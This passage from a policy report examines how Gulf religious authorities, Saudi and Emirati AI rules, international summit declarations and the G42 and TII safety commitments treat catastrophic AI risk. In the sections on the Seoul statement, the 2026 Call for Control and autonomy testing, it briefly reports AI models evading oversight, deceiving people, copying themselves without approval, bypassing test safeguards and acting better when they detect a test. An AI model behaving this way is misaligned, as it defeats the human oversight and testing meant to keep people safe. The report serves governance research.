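| Riyadh Charter, September 2024 | Unintended harm, discrimination, exclusion from AI's benefits | Caution, human control, accountability, compensation |
| Fiqh Academy resolution, May 2025 | Unlawful uses, insults to religion, breaches of privacy and rights, threats to security, dishonesty | Six conditions, further study |
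| Bin Bayyah's Dubai speech, October 2025 | AI without conscience; technology as a means of destruction | A global ethical framework |
| UAE sermon, December 2025 | Laziness, wasted time, unchecked output, corruption | Learning, verification, religious and national values |

Officials responsible for mosques have expressed similar views. At a meeting of Gulf Islamic affairs ministers in Kuwait in October 2025, Omar Al Darei, the head of the UAE's Islamic affairs authority, called AI a reality that Muslims must embrace "with a balanced vision", according to The Tribune's *UAE calls for AI balanced vision in religious affairs*. He also presented the UAE's use of AI in sermons and mosques as a model.

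The extinction warnings of September 2026 may not have done much to change how religious authorities in the Gulf speak of AI. On 11 September, the day before Amodei called for a slowdown, Arab News, a Saudi newspaper, ran a state news agency item titled *AI's role in religious awareness highlighted* (2026). Two weeks later it published *Muslim World League hosts New York event on 'AI for all'* (2026). The headlines are about usefulness and access, though speakers in New York may have raised dangers too.

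### Should a machine issue fatwas?

Chatbots now answer questions that Muslims used to take to a mufti, a scholar qualified to issue fatwas. Clerics therefore have a professional reason to think about what people should delegate to machines. The Fiqh Academy's resolution does not cover AI-generated fatwas. The UAE Fatwa Council has advised people to use only official sources, which seems to exclude a chatbot's rulings, although its warning was about social media.

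Scholars outside the Gulf have been more explicit. *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas*, a page from the Malaysian university UMK, accepts AI as a research aid but says it must never take over the mufti's authority. AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Yaqeen Institute, a Muslim research organisation in North America. They accept that AI could help Muslims who have no scholar nearby, but they argue that a model, unlike a scholar, cannot explain how it reached a ruling or answer for it to God and the community.

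AbuTaleb and colleagues would keep this ban even if developers could prevent major errors, because people might get used to instant answers and stop consulting living scholars. They object to where delegation might lead as well as to the machine's current performance. Someone could make almost the same argument against letting AI agents run a power grid.

### Four concepts and how they bear on catastrophe

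***Maslaha*** means public interest or benefit. Jurists weigh it against harm by considering five things Islamic law aims to protect: religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. Human extinction would destroy all five. A legal maxim also gives preventing harm priority over securing benefits, which seems to favour slowing AI development.

But the maxim can't mean that any risk outweighs any benefit, because that would forbid Muslims from driving cars. AbuTaleb and colleagues say that definite harms should count for more than speculative benefits. A supporter of the Abu Dhabi campus could use the same distinction to defend it, arguing that better medical diagnosis is a fairly definite benefit, while the catastrophe is speculative.

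The principle of *sadd al-dhara'i* (blocking the means to harm) allows a jurist to forbid something lawful because it is likely to lead to harm. AbuTaleb and colleagues apply it to AI fatwas. A jurist could also apply it to publishing the weights of a model that might teach a novice to make a pathogen.

Saudi Arabia gave one answer to how likely a harm must be for this principle to apply, though in a very different case. Clerics had used the principle to defend the ban on women driving. When King Salman lifted the ban in 2017, his order described their objections as concerns about possible harms that were neither certain nor highly probable. By that standard, Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% might not justify any ban. A jurist could reply that a danger to everyone's life needs much less proof than a danger to public morals.

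***Khilafa*** is human stewardship of the earth. The Emirati sermon quotes a verse in which God makes people "successors upon the earth" to test them in what he has given them, as a reason to make good use of AI. The same verse could support a warning about loss of control, because people who could no longer correct their AI systems would have given up the role in which God was testing them.

*Amana* is a trust, something a person holds for someone else. A man who looks after his neighbour's savings must return them and may not gamble with them. The sermon calls AI itself a trust, so the duty is to use it properly. If the trust were other people's lives instead, the duty would fall mainly on developers, and Coxon's accusation that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" would fit easily into a sermon.

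None of the Gulf statements in the table appears to use the four concepts in these ways. The arguments are available, but a scholar with some standing would have to make them.

### Does belief in God's decree make people calm?

Most Muslims believe that nothing happens unless God has decreed it, but this doctrine does not require them to be passive. That weakens one explanation for calm about AI in Muslim societies, which is that believers leave the future to God. The sermon quotes a saying of the Prophet Muhammad, "Strive for what benefits you", which goes on to tell believers who suffer a misfortune to accept it as God's decree instead of dwelling on what they might have done. Because acceptance comes after the misfortune, only the instruction to strive is useful for a catastrophe that nobody survives.

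In another well-known story, the caliph Umar turned back from Syria because of a plague. When a companion asked whether he was fleeing God's decree, Umar said he was fleeing from one decree of God to another.

In the same spirit, Saudi Arabia's Council of Senior Scholars approved suspending congregational prayers in most of the kingdom's mosques in 2020 to slow the spread of Covid-19. The government later restricted the hajj, which normally draws about two million pilgrims, to a small number of people already in the country. Belief in divine decree was evidently compatible with precautions that severely disrupted worship. But the state wanted those precautions, and the virus was already killing people, so the clerics did not have to persuade anyone of a distant danger.

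Surveys don't support the simple version of the explanation either, since people in Saudi Arabia and the UAE are almost as concerned about AI's risks as people elsewhere. But none of the main AI surveys in the Gulf appears to compare more and less religious people, so religious belief could still calm some respondents without this being visible in the national averages, especially in the UAE, where the sample probably included many non-Muslims.

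### AI and the end of the world

Belief in a foretold end of the world could affect how people see the risk of human extinction from AI in particular. In Islamic tradition, several events precede the last hour, including the appearance of the Dajjal, a one-eyed deceiver, and the return of Jesus. Many Muslims also expect the Mahdi, a leader who will restore justice. Someone who is sure that these events must come first has a reason to think AI cannot wipe out humanity before then. But this belief would not rule out an engineered pandemic that killed a billion people, or an AI system that nobody could switch off.

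Islamic tradition does not encourage people to wait passively for the end of the world. The Quran says that only God knows when it will come, and according to a saying attributed to the Prophet Muhammad, a person holding a palm shoot when it comes should plant it anyway.

It is unclear how many people in the Gulf expect the world to end soon. In *The World's Muslims: Unity and Diversity* (2012), the Pew Research Center found that 72% of Muslims in Iraq and 67% in Tunisia expected the Mahdi's return in their lifetime, but the survey did not include the Gulf states. These figures also do not show whether people who expect his return worry less about other dangers.

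The better evidence for a calming effect comes from American Christians. In *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance to Addressing Global Climate Change*, Barker and Bearce (2013) found that Americans who believed in the Second Coming were less likely to support government action on global warming. They argue that people who expect the world to end have less reason to make sacrifices for its distant future. Something similar might happen with AI in the Gulf, but a study of American views on the climate is weak evidence for it. Researchers also expect AI to become dangerous much sooner than the worst effects of climate change arrive, so disregard for the distant future would matter less.

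Some Muslims see AI as a sign that the end is near. A saying in al-Tirmidhi's ninth-century collection predicts that, before the last hour, a man's whip and the strap of his sandal will speak to him. People discussing religion online have linked this saying to smartphones and talking machines. Others compare AI to the Dajjal, who is supposed to mislead people with false miracles. The columnist Fawzia Rashid has also used "satanic" language about AI.

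Comparisons between AI and the Dajjal, the persuasive deceiver of Islamic end-times tradition, hardly calm people, but they may draw attention away from practical remedies. Muslims traditionally recite verses from the Quran's eighteenth chapter for protection against the Dajjal, so a believer who takes the comparison literally may see little point in asking who can shut down a data centre. For a less literal reader, the story might make it easier to imagine a model that lies to its operators. The official statements avoid end-times language about AI, which would be awkward for governments that want people to adopt the technology.

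### Clerics and the state

Like newspaper columnists, religious scholars could probably discuss the danger in general terms with little risk to themselves, and bin Bayyah's remark about a means of destruction comes close. One obstacle may be a lack of expertise. AbuTaleb and colleagues say that a jurist must understand how a technology works before ruling on it, and they criticise Muslim scholars for responding to social media only after it had changed people's habits. The same delay could be happening with frontier AI.

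Official religion probably does discourage criticism of domestic AI programmes. A worshipper who has heard in a Friday sermon that thanking the country's leaders for AI is a religious duty may feel that objecting to the programme is ungrateful as well as risky. Imams who disagree have no obvious way to tell their congregations, because the state authority sets the sermon.

Saudi scholars have opposed the state before, notably in the 1980s, but the government has since made independent preaching dangerous. In 2017 it arrested Salman al-Odah, a cleric with millions of followers online, after he welcomed a possible reconciliation with Qatar. After that arrest, a preacher would need strong convictions about AI to challenge a project of the crown prince. The state's hold over scholars therefore explains the lack of debate better than Islamic teaching does, since scholars could use that teaching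 to argue for caution.

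## Which risks do Gulf AI ethics principles name?

The Gulf states' AI principles mostly name bias, privacy breaches, unreliable systems and decisions that nobody can explain. A few official texts go further. Dubai's 2019 principles mention superintelligence, and Saudi guidance from 2025 covers scientific models that could endanger the public. But little of this guidance is legally binding, and the Saudi risk categories include no test for dangerous abilities.

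### From Dubai in 2019 to Riyadh in 2026

Smart Dubai, then the city's digital office, published its AI principles in 2019. Besides fairness and transparency, it called for human control over AI, tight limits on lethal autonomous weapons and planning for long-term risks. It also asked developers to disclose any work on AI that repeatedly improves itself, and called for close monitoring of that work.

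The UAE's federal texts list more familiar concerns. The headings of *AI Ethics Principles & Guidelines* (2022), from the UAE AI minister's office (MOCAI), include fairness, accountability, transparency and "robust, safe and secure AI". A 2024 national charter has twelve principles, including safety, privacy and human oversight.

Saudi Arabia's SDAIA has issued three main texts. Its *AI Ethics Principles* (2023) apply to public bodies, companies, non-profits and individuals that develop or adopt AI. Its *Generative AI Principles for the Public* (2025) add advice on chatbots and similar tools. In April 2026 it published a national framework for managing AI risks, which the law firm Gowling WLG summarises in *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*.

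| Text | Legal force | Main risks named | Who should act | Closest references to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubai principles, 2019 | Voluntary | Unfair or opaque decisions, deception, long-term risks | Organisations that build or use AI | Superintelligence, self-improving AI, autonomous weapons |
| UAE principles, 2022 | Guidance | Unfairness, opacity, unsafe or insecure systems | Developers and operators | Robustness and safety |
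| Saudi ethics principles, 2023 | Not binding | Bias, privacy breaches, social scoring, exploitation of children | Everyone who develops or adopts AI | Ban on systems that threaten people's safety; theft of model weights |
| UAE charter, 2024 | Statement of principles | Bias, privacy breaches, unsafe systems | Developers and users | Human oversight |
| Saudi generative AI principles, 2025 | Guidance | Deepfakes, safety threats, false information, data leaks, exam fraud, copyright | Developers, users and cloud providers | Dangerous training data; models for protein synthesis |
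| Saudi risk framework, 2026 | Guidance | Seven categories, from bias to harmful use | All public and private organisations | Loss of human control; a "catastrophic" impact rating; stopping a system |

### Six national strategies compared

The best evidence on Qatar, Oman, Bahrain and Kuwait comes from *AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025), which compares one national AI strategy from each of the six Gulf states. The strategies were published between 2018 and 2024, and the paper also covers related laws and policies up to January 2025. It coded the documents against a fixed list of themes, with good agreement between coders (Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

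| Principle | Strategies that mention it |
|---|---|
| Privacy and data protection | All six |
| Accountability | All except Oman |
| Transparency | All except Qatar |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Saudi Arabia, UAE, Bahrain, Oman |
| Human oversight and control | UAE, Bahrain, Oman |
| Robustness and safety | UAE, Kuwait, Oman |
| Benefit to humanity | Qatar |

Albous and colleagues also scored each principle as ln(6/n), where n is the number of strategies that mention it. Privacy appears in six strategies and scores 0, while benefit to humanity appears in one and scores about 1.79. The score therefore measures how rare a principle is, not how much the governments care about it. A strategy that mentions safety once counts the same as one with a whole chapter on it.

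Human oversight and safety each appear in only half of the strategies, and Saudi Arabia's strategy mentions neither. However, "reliability and safety" is one of the seven Saudi ethics principles, so a country's strategy is an incomplete guide to its policy. The study's list of principles has no entry for extinction or loss of control, so its results cannot show whether any strategy mentions them.

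A line from Bahrain comes closest to naming a catastrophic risk: "Humans should always be in control of AI systems and their use." The sentence before it is about AI replacing human judgement, so the drafters were probably thinking of officials who let software decide for them. The study is also inconsistent about whether Bahrain has a comprehensive strategy.

Economic diversification and culture are also prominent concerns. All six governments want AI to make their economies less dependent on oil and gas, and Albous and colleagues found that human control over decisions received less emphasis than growth and innovation. Qatar's strategy requires its AI rules to fit the country's social, cultural and religious norms. Albous and colleagues say facial recognition, for example, might conflict with Gulf ideas of modesty and personal space.

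### Guidance instead of law

Albous and colleagues call the Gulf's approach "soft regulation", meaning governments rely more on strategies and ethical principles than on binding rules. In 2024 the six states produced four new governance documents on AI but only one new legal provision. None had a comprehensive AI law by January 2025. The six states also share an advisory manual on AI ethics through the Gulf Cooperation Council.

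The binding rules that affect AI mostly concern personal data. Since September 2023, for example, the Dubai International Financial Centre has regulated how autonomous systems process such data. These rules protect bank customers, but a model can explain how to make a pathogen without processing personal data.

Saudi Arabia has no law specific to AI, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, and SDAIA's ethics principles are not legally binding, according to Lexology's *Artificial Intelligence Law*. The principles are nevertheless strictly worded. GCC BDI's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0* notes that SDAIA dropped an earlier option to seek an exemption, and it describes systems with unacceptable risk as "prohibited". A company could apparently ignore that prohibition without breaking the law, unless its system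 also violated another law, such as one on data protection. Registration with SDAIA is voluntary, and organisations that take part can earn badges.

In July 2026, the Saudi communications regulator also described its guide to AI adoption for technology companies as advisory and non-binding.

Albous and colleagues warn that relying on guidance could lead to "ethicswashing", in which governments or companies publish principles that nobody enforces. But guidance is quicker to change than law. SDAIA moved from broad principles in 2023 to specific advice on risky scientific models in 2025. Gowling WLG expects the 2026 framework to influence enforcement and liability decisions.

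Legal force may also matter less where the state owns the main developer. The Saudi government could order Humain to withdraw a model without passing a law. But if it gave no such order, outsiders would have no rule to point to and might never find out that anyone had considered a withdrawal.

### Running a pathogen through the Saudi scheme

SDAIA's ethics principles sort AI systems into four categories:

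1. **Little or no risk.** Systems such as spam filters face no restrictions, though SDAIA recommends that they follow the principles.
2. **Limited risk.** The principles apply. SDAIA's example is software related to function, development and performance.
3. **High risk.** Systems that endanger fundamental human rights must also undergo assessments before and after a check of their conformity, and their developers must consider any relevant legal requirements.
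4. **Unacceptable risk.** SDAIA does not allow systems that pose an unacceptable danger to people's safety, livelihoods or rights. Its examples are social scoring, the exploitation of children and the distortion of behaviour in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm.

Suppose a Saudi company builds a general-purpose model to draft letters and write code. The model could also guide a novice through making a pathogen, but the company has not tested it for that.

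The model's purpose resembles that of ordinary office software, which would put it in the limited-risk category, but its abilities put it in the unacceptable one because an epidemic threatens people's safety. The scheme works if the company knows about the ability and is willing to act. SDAIA also wants developers to study risks while planning and building a system and to monitor it after release, so a careful company would have several chances to discover the problem. But the categories don't list abilities to test for or set a threshold at which a small chance of disaster becomes unacceptable.

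The scheme probably has this weakness because it was modelled on the European Union's original proposal for its AI Act. Its four categories closely resemble the EU's, which suited products with one clear use, such as software that sorts job applications. The EU later added separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, partly because of the risks of biological weapons and loss of control, but SDAIA's scheme has no equivalent.

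The 2025 guidance fills part of the gap. SDAIA tells developers to reduce the amount of dangerous information in training data and recommends checking both users' requests and models' answers. It also says scientists should not release models that could threaten safety, such as those for protein synthesis, unless users first verify their identity and explain their research. If the company followed this advice, it would train its model on less dangerous information about pathogens, and the model would refuse more questions about them.

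SDAIA also wants cloud companies to ask for passports or similar documents before they rent out AI chips. It proposes this as a defence against deepfake fraud, but the same check could make it harder for a terrorist group to train or run a dangerous model anonymously.

However, the advice on verifying users is meant for scientific models, and the company sells an office assistant. The assistant's safeguards would also be easy to remove if the company published the model's weights or someone stole them. The 2023 principles do at least call for protecting weights from unauthorised access.

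### Why a possible epidemic scores "medium"

The 2026 framework comes closest to offering a method for weighing a catastrophe. Under it, an organisation rates a harm's likelihood and severity, each from 1 to 4, then multiplies the two numbers.

| Score | Likelihood per year | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rare: below 1% | Low |
| 2 | Unlikely: 1 to 10% | Medium |
| 3 | Likely: 10 to 50% | High |
| 4 | Near-certain: 50% or more | Catastrophic |

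A result of 1 or 2 is a low risk, 3 to 6 is medium, 8 to 12 is high and 16 is catastrophic. If a company thinks there is a 0.5% chance each year that somebody will use its model to start an epidemic, the likelihood is 1 and the impact is 4. Multiplying them gives 4, a medium risk. If such an epidemic killed a million people, the expected toll would be 5,000 deaths a year.

SDAIA's worked example is a government agency that uses a language model to draft memos and meeting summaries, with a person checking everything. SDAIA identifies eight risks in this example and rates all of them medium as well. The epidemic could therefore get the same rating as a mistake in a meeting summary.

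A catastrophe gets the top rating only if it has at least a 50% chance of happening within a year. The scale also rates large leaks of sensitive data and threats to public safety as equally catastrophic. Evan Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, or just over 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly. That would score 8, a high risk. But his estimate covers AI as a whole. Any one Saudi model's share would presumably be far below 1% a year, which would bring the score back to 4.

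After a medium score, an organisation can redesign, restrict or stop the system, or accept a risk that falls within agreed limits. The framework leaves organisations to base their internal policies on their own risk tolerance. That is reasonable when a company is risking its own money, but most victims of an epidemic would have had no say in the decision. The framework also sets no rules for testing models, though a company can set its own thresholds for dangerous abilities, as G42 has done in its safety framework.

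The 2026 framework lists "loss of human control" under human-machine interaction, beside over-reliance and excessive trust. So the phrase probably refers to people handing over too many decisions, such as a doctor who stops questioning a diagnostic program. Another category is closer to an AI system escaping control, because it covers systems that act in unintended ways and risks from several systems working together.

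The seven categories closely match those of the AI Risk Repository, a public database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The repository's subcategories include weapons that cause mass harm, dangerous capabilities and AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes. If SDAIA borrowed from the repository, as seems likely, the Saudi officials who wrote the framework had seen a list that included catastrophic risks.

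### What officials and reporters learn to look for

Official definitions of risk affect what organisations spend time on. SDAIA's AI ethics guide for executives (2024) introduces the subject with concerns about bias, discrimination and human rights violations. Another Saudi guide identifies more than 100 types of bias, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An executive who reads both will know what to ask a supplier about unfair training data, but may not think to ask whether a model can help with biological weapons.

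The choice of who is responsible has a similar effect. Under the 2023 principles, an organisation's chief data officer sets its ethical standards for AI. That officer should be good at spotting a privacy breach but would need a biologist's help to judge whether a chatbot's answers about viruses were dangerous. Organisations then produce privacy reviews and bias audits, which officials can announce and reporters can cover.

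A news report on the 2026 framework shows how public accounts can omit catastrophic risks. The Saudi daily Okaz listed the framework's seven categories of risk as privacy, cybersecurity, fairness, reliability and safety, transparency, accountability, and social and environmental harm. These are almost the same as the framework's seven ethical principles. They do not include harmful use or loss of human control, which both appear in Gowling WLG's much more detailed account. The mistake, if it was one, could have come from the newspaper or from an official announcement. Either way, Okaz's readers did not learn that a Saudi authority had listed loss of human control as a risk, which would have been a good reason to ask what Humain was doing about it.

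The word "ethics" may narrow the range of risks that the principles name. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares research on AI ethics with research on AI safety. Its examples of ethics risks include inconsistent decisions and the erosion of communities' shared knowledge, while its examples of safety risks include AI that pursues unintended goals and the design of biochemical weapons. A government that commissions a set of ethics principles will probably consult people who work on ethics risks.

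It is hard to tell how much influence these definitions have. Officials may write about bias because they already care about it, so the texts may reflect their priorities more than shape them. Gulf newspapers also printed warnings of extinction in September 2026 despite these texts.

### Nearer harms, and codes elsewhere

Officials have good reasons to put everyday harms first. Biased software can keep a Saudi applicant from getting a job this year, whereas no AI system has yet started an epidemic. Most organisations covered by the principles also use AI that somebody else built. A hospital in Jeddah needs advice on protecting patients' records but would gain little from instructions for testing how well a model answers questions about viruses. The case for putting everyday harms first is much weaker for Humain or TII, which build general-purpose models themselves.

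Ethics codes in other countries had similar priorities. Albous and colleagues cite a 2023 review of 200 AI guidelines from around the world, in which transparency, justice, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy were prominent. SDAIA's guide for executives counts more than 173 such documents and notes that most are non-binding. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) identifies the risks that regulations in the EU, the United States and China have in common, mainly privacy violations, discrimination, misrepresentation, automated decisions and advice in heavily regulated fields. Only one shared category, the unsafe operation of autonomous systems, is close to loss of control.

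This comparison shows only what the three had in common, and individual governments sometimes went further. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results, including those related to biological weapons. But that was an order to a few companies, not a general code of ethics. The Gulf's codes look fairly ordinary beside others of their time, so they cannot explain much of any difference between public debate in the Gulf and elsewhere.

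Dubai's experience also suggests that naming a danger in an official text does not necessarily start a debate about it. The city's 2019 principles called for close monitoring of self-improving AI, seven years before Jacob Coxon accused American companies of racing to build it. The Dubai daily Emarat Al Youm could have asked the city's officials what had become of that advice when it covered his warning.

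## What have Gulf governments and companies signed abroad?

Gulf governments have described catastrophic AI risk more plainly in statements they signed abroad than in most of their own AI guidance. Saudi Arabia and the UAE agreed in 2023 that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm, and in 2024 that a model might deceive people or copy itself without permission. In September 2026, the UAE and Bahrain joined a call for human control of AI. Two Abu Dhabi developers, G42 and TII, promised to define the risks they would not accept, but TII missed the deadline. Saudi newspapers reported some of these commitments, usually with more detail about the kingdom's role than about the dangers.

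### From Bletchley to the Paris Call

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) describes a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through either intentional misuse or unintended problems of control. The participants were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

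Saudi Arabia and the UAE were the only Gulf states among the 28 countries. Britain chose whom to invite, so the absence of the other four does not show that they disagreed with the declaration. Endorsing it also committed governments to little. They resolved to study the risks together, but each could classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws.

Six months later, ministers from both countries endorsed a much more specific text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that a frontier model might help terrorists or other non-state groups develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and that a model might evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without approval. Such evasion is close to the standard loss-of-control scenario, in which an AI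 agent moves to servers its operators cannot reach.

In the Seoul statement, the ministers accepted a role in managing the risks of frontier models in their own jurisdictions and in promoting credible outside tests of any dangerous ones developed there. They also planned to identify thresholds at which risks would be severe without extra safeguards, and hoped to have proposals for the next summit in Paris. Nearly two years after Seoul, SDAIA published a national risk framework that had no rules for testing models.

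The summits in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026 focused more on access to AI and its economic benefits. The UAE joined the Paris statement, which contains much less about severe risks than the Seoul statement.

The extinction warnings of September 2026 put control of AI back on the diplomatic agenda. On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. The group included the Emirati foreign minister, Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan, and his Bahraini counterpart, Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani. The group noted that capable AI systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. It wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent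 evaluators enough access to judge the risks.

The signatories also asked UN members to consider an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed certain thresholds. Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, had made a similar proposal in May 2023, comparing policing AI to watching for uranium enrichment. But 17 days after the UAE's foreign minister joined the call, Al Olama told CNBC that people were greatly exaggerating what AI systems could do. A government can want inspections and still think the danger is exaggerated, but an Emirati who followed both ministers would have had trouble telling how worried the government was.

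Bahrain went furthest that autumn, signing the Paris Call on 9 November with Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. It would focus on misuse, including for cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control".

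Bahrain is a surprising signatory to the Paris Call because its AI sector is small, but this also means that the commitment requires little of it. Most of the work would fall to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which also signed. No Gulf company signed. Bahrain has a seat on the UN Security Council in 2026 and 2027, and the council discussed AI on 23 September, so its diplomats had a reason to take an interest. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the agreement was too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. France and Canada published slightly different wordings. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian version leaves it out.

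| Text | Gulf signatories | Closest reference to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Saudi Arabia, UAE | "Catastrophic" harm through misuse or problems of control |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Saudi Arabia, UAE | Chemical and biological weapons; models that evade oversight |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | G42, TII | Risks that developers consider intolerable |
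| Call for Control, September 2026 | UAE, Bahrain | AI systems that get round safeguards; need for human control |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Bahrain | Weapons of mass destruction; loss of control |

Qatar, Kuwait and Oman are on none of these lists. Saudi Arabia is on neither of the 2026 lists, though both texts stayed open to new signatories after their launch.

### Gulf members of two expert panels

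Saudi Arabia and the UAE also have nominees on the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*, the research review led by Yoshua Bengio. Governments and international organisations nominate the panel's members. Saudi Arabia chose Fahad Albalawi, a senior AI adviser at SDAIA, and the UAE chose Noora AlMalek, an associate project manager in the federal government's AI office. According to the UK government's July 2025 list of members, the panel advises Bengio on the report's content, and its members are to "share and promote" the findings in their own countries.

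The last duty matters most for public debate because it gives an SDAIA official and an Emirati official an explicit reason to talk at home about biological weapons and loss of control, which the report covers. They would be passing on the conclusions of an international review that their governments had supported, which is much safer than offering a personal opinion about Humain or G42.

Tuka Alhanai, a researcher at New York University's Abu Dhabi campus, sits on a separate UN panel, the one that warned of catastrophic harm shortly before the UN's Geneva meeting in July 2026. She is the only one of its 40 members listed under a Gulf state. According to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, she works on robust machine-learning systems that support sensitive human decisions and is a founding partner of an AI services firm.

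Alhanai was on the panel, so journalists in Abu Dhabi had a well-placed local expert to ask about the warnings that September, although a panel's joint warning does not show what each member thinks is likely.

### What G42 and TII promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the day before the ministers issued their statement, G42 and TII joined 14 other developers in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The others included Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and one Chinese company, Zhipu AI. Stickings explained the pledge in The National's *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge*. Each developer would decide which risks were intolerable and, before the Paris summit, publish guidelines for measuring them. If it could not reduce a risk enough, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

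Suppose a developer decides it would be intolerable for its model to guide a novice through making a pathogen. It tests a new model with biologists and finds that the model can do this. The developer then trains the model to refuse such requests and tests it again. If the biologists can still get the instructions, the developer has promised to stop.

The promise is stricter than anything in the Saudi or Emirati AI principles, because it could require a developer to end a project. But it is voluntary, and each developer sets its own limits, so a careless developer could set them too high to have any effect. A developer that runs its own tests also has a financial reason not to test thoroughly.

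More organisations joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list by the evaluation group METR, covers 20 organisations, none of them Saudi. Humain did not exist until a year after the Seoul summit, but it could still publish a policy.

### G42's safety framework

G42 announced its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025, a few days before the deadline, in a press release that mentioned both the Seoul commitments and the Bletchley Declaration (G42, 2025). METR and SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, helped develop the framework.

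The framework sets capability thresholds for biological threats, cybersecurity and autonomous decision-making. If a model approaches a threshold, G42 says it will add safeguards, change the model's behaviour or limit its deployment. For example, if a model could give users dangerous information about pathogens, G42 might filter out dangerous questions, train the model to refuse them or offer it only to approved laboratories. The Seoul pledge would require G42 to abandon the model if none of these measures was enough.

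G42 has undertaken to check for dangerous abilities whatever the product is for, which fills a gap in SDAIA's risk categories. How much this protects people depends on where each threshold is set. A model that only corrects a novice's mistakes could already be dangerous, so a biological threshold that requires a model to replace an entire expert team would be too high. The press release describes the thresholds as clear but does not give their levels.

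G42 also launched the "X-Risks Leaderboard", a public platform that scores models on cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks. "X-risk" is researchers' shorthand for existential risk, so a company close to Abu Dhabi's rulers has named a product after the idea of human extinction. The leaderboard does not seem to cover autonomous decision-making, the threshold closest to loss of control. If so, it gives the public no scores for the danger that Hubinger and Coxon warned about in September 2026.

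The omission may be because autonomy is harder to test than knowledge of viruses. Evaluators can ask a model thousands of questions about viruses and count the correct answers. To test autonomy, they have to give an agent tools and long tasks and judge what it tried to do. An agent that detects the test might also behave better than it would in real use.

G42's Frontier AI Governance Board checks that models comply with the framework and handles incidents. G42 names four members, all of whom work for the company: Andrew Jackson, its chief responsible AI officer, and its head of technology risk, general counsel and head of responsible AI. Jackson is also chief executive of Inception, the G42 subsidiary that develops language models, so he could have to decide whether his own subsidiary's product was too dangerous to release. People who build models understand them best, and many American companies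 also rely on staff for these decisions, but a board with outside members would find it easier to refuse a release.

**Audits and reports.** G42 promised internal audits, an annual external review and a transparency report on its main safety findings. On that schedule, the first external review would be due by early 2026. A useful report would list the models G42 tested, how close each came to a threshold and what the company changed as a result. Without those details, readers could not tell whether any model was safe.

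The framework seems to concern models that G42 develops or deploys, but the Abu Dhabi campus will also run other companies' models. OpenAI, a partner in Stargate UAE, has its own safety policy. If an OpenAI model began to evade its operators in Abu Dhabi, the companies' contract would probably determine whether OpenAI, which knows the model, or G42, which is closer to the machines, had to act first.

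### TII and open models

TII had not published a safety framework when METR compiled its list after the Paris deadline, though it may have done so since. Five other signatories had not published one either, including the French company Mistral AI and the American company Inflection AI, so a missing framework is not a sign that the Gulf is particularly indifferent to safety.

TII publishes the weights of its Falcon models. When it signed the commitments, its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, told The National that TII was committed to open source and that trustworthiness and safety had to stay "at the core" of the technology's development. These aims can conflict, because TII cannot withdraw a model once its weights are public.

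TII would therefore have to rely almost entirely on tests before release, so it needs thresholds even more than G42 does for equally capable models. TII might reply that Falcon is too weak to be dangerous. That could well be true, and the Seoul commitments give TII a simple way to show it, by publishing its thresholds and test results. A Gulf newspaper could ask for both without claiming that Falcon is a threat.

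### The Riyadh ethics forum

UNESCO held its fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Riyadh from 14 to 17 September 2026. It began two days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. SDAIA organised the forum with UNESCO and ICAIRE, an AI research and ethics centre in Riyadh. About 1,200 people took part, including more than 100 speakers.

Speakers at the forum did mention the growing alarm about AI. According to an Arabic report by China's Xinhua news agency, SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, said concerns about how fast advanced AI is developing meant countries had to turn UNESCO's ethics principles into enforceable policies and effective tools for managing risk. Tomas Lamanauskas, the deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, said the forum came amid growing fears about AI safety and the oversight of AI's increasing abilities. He also mentioned jobs and the energy and water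 that data centres use.

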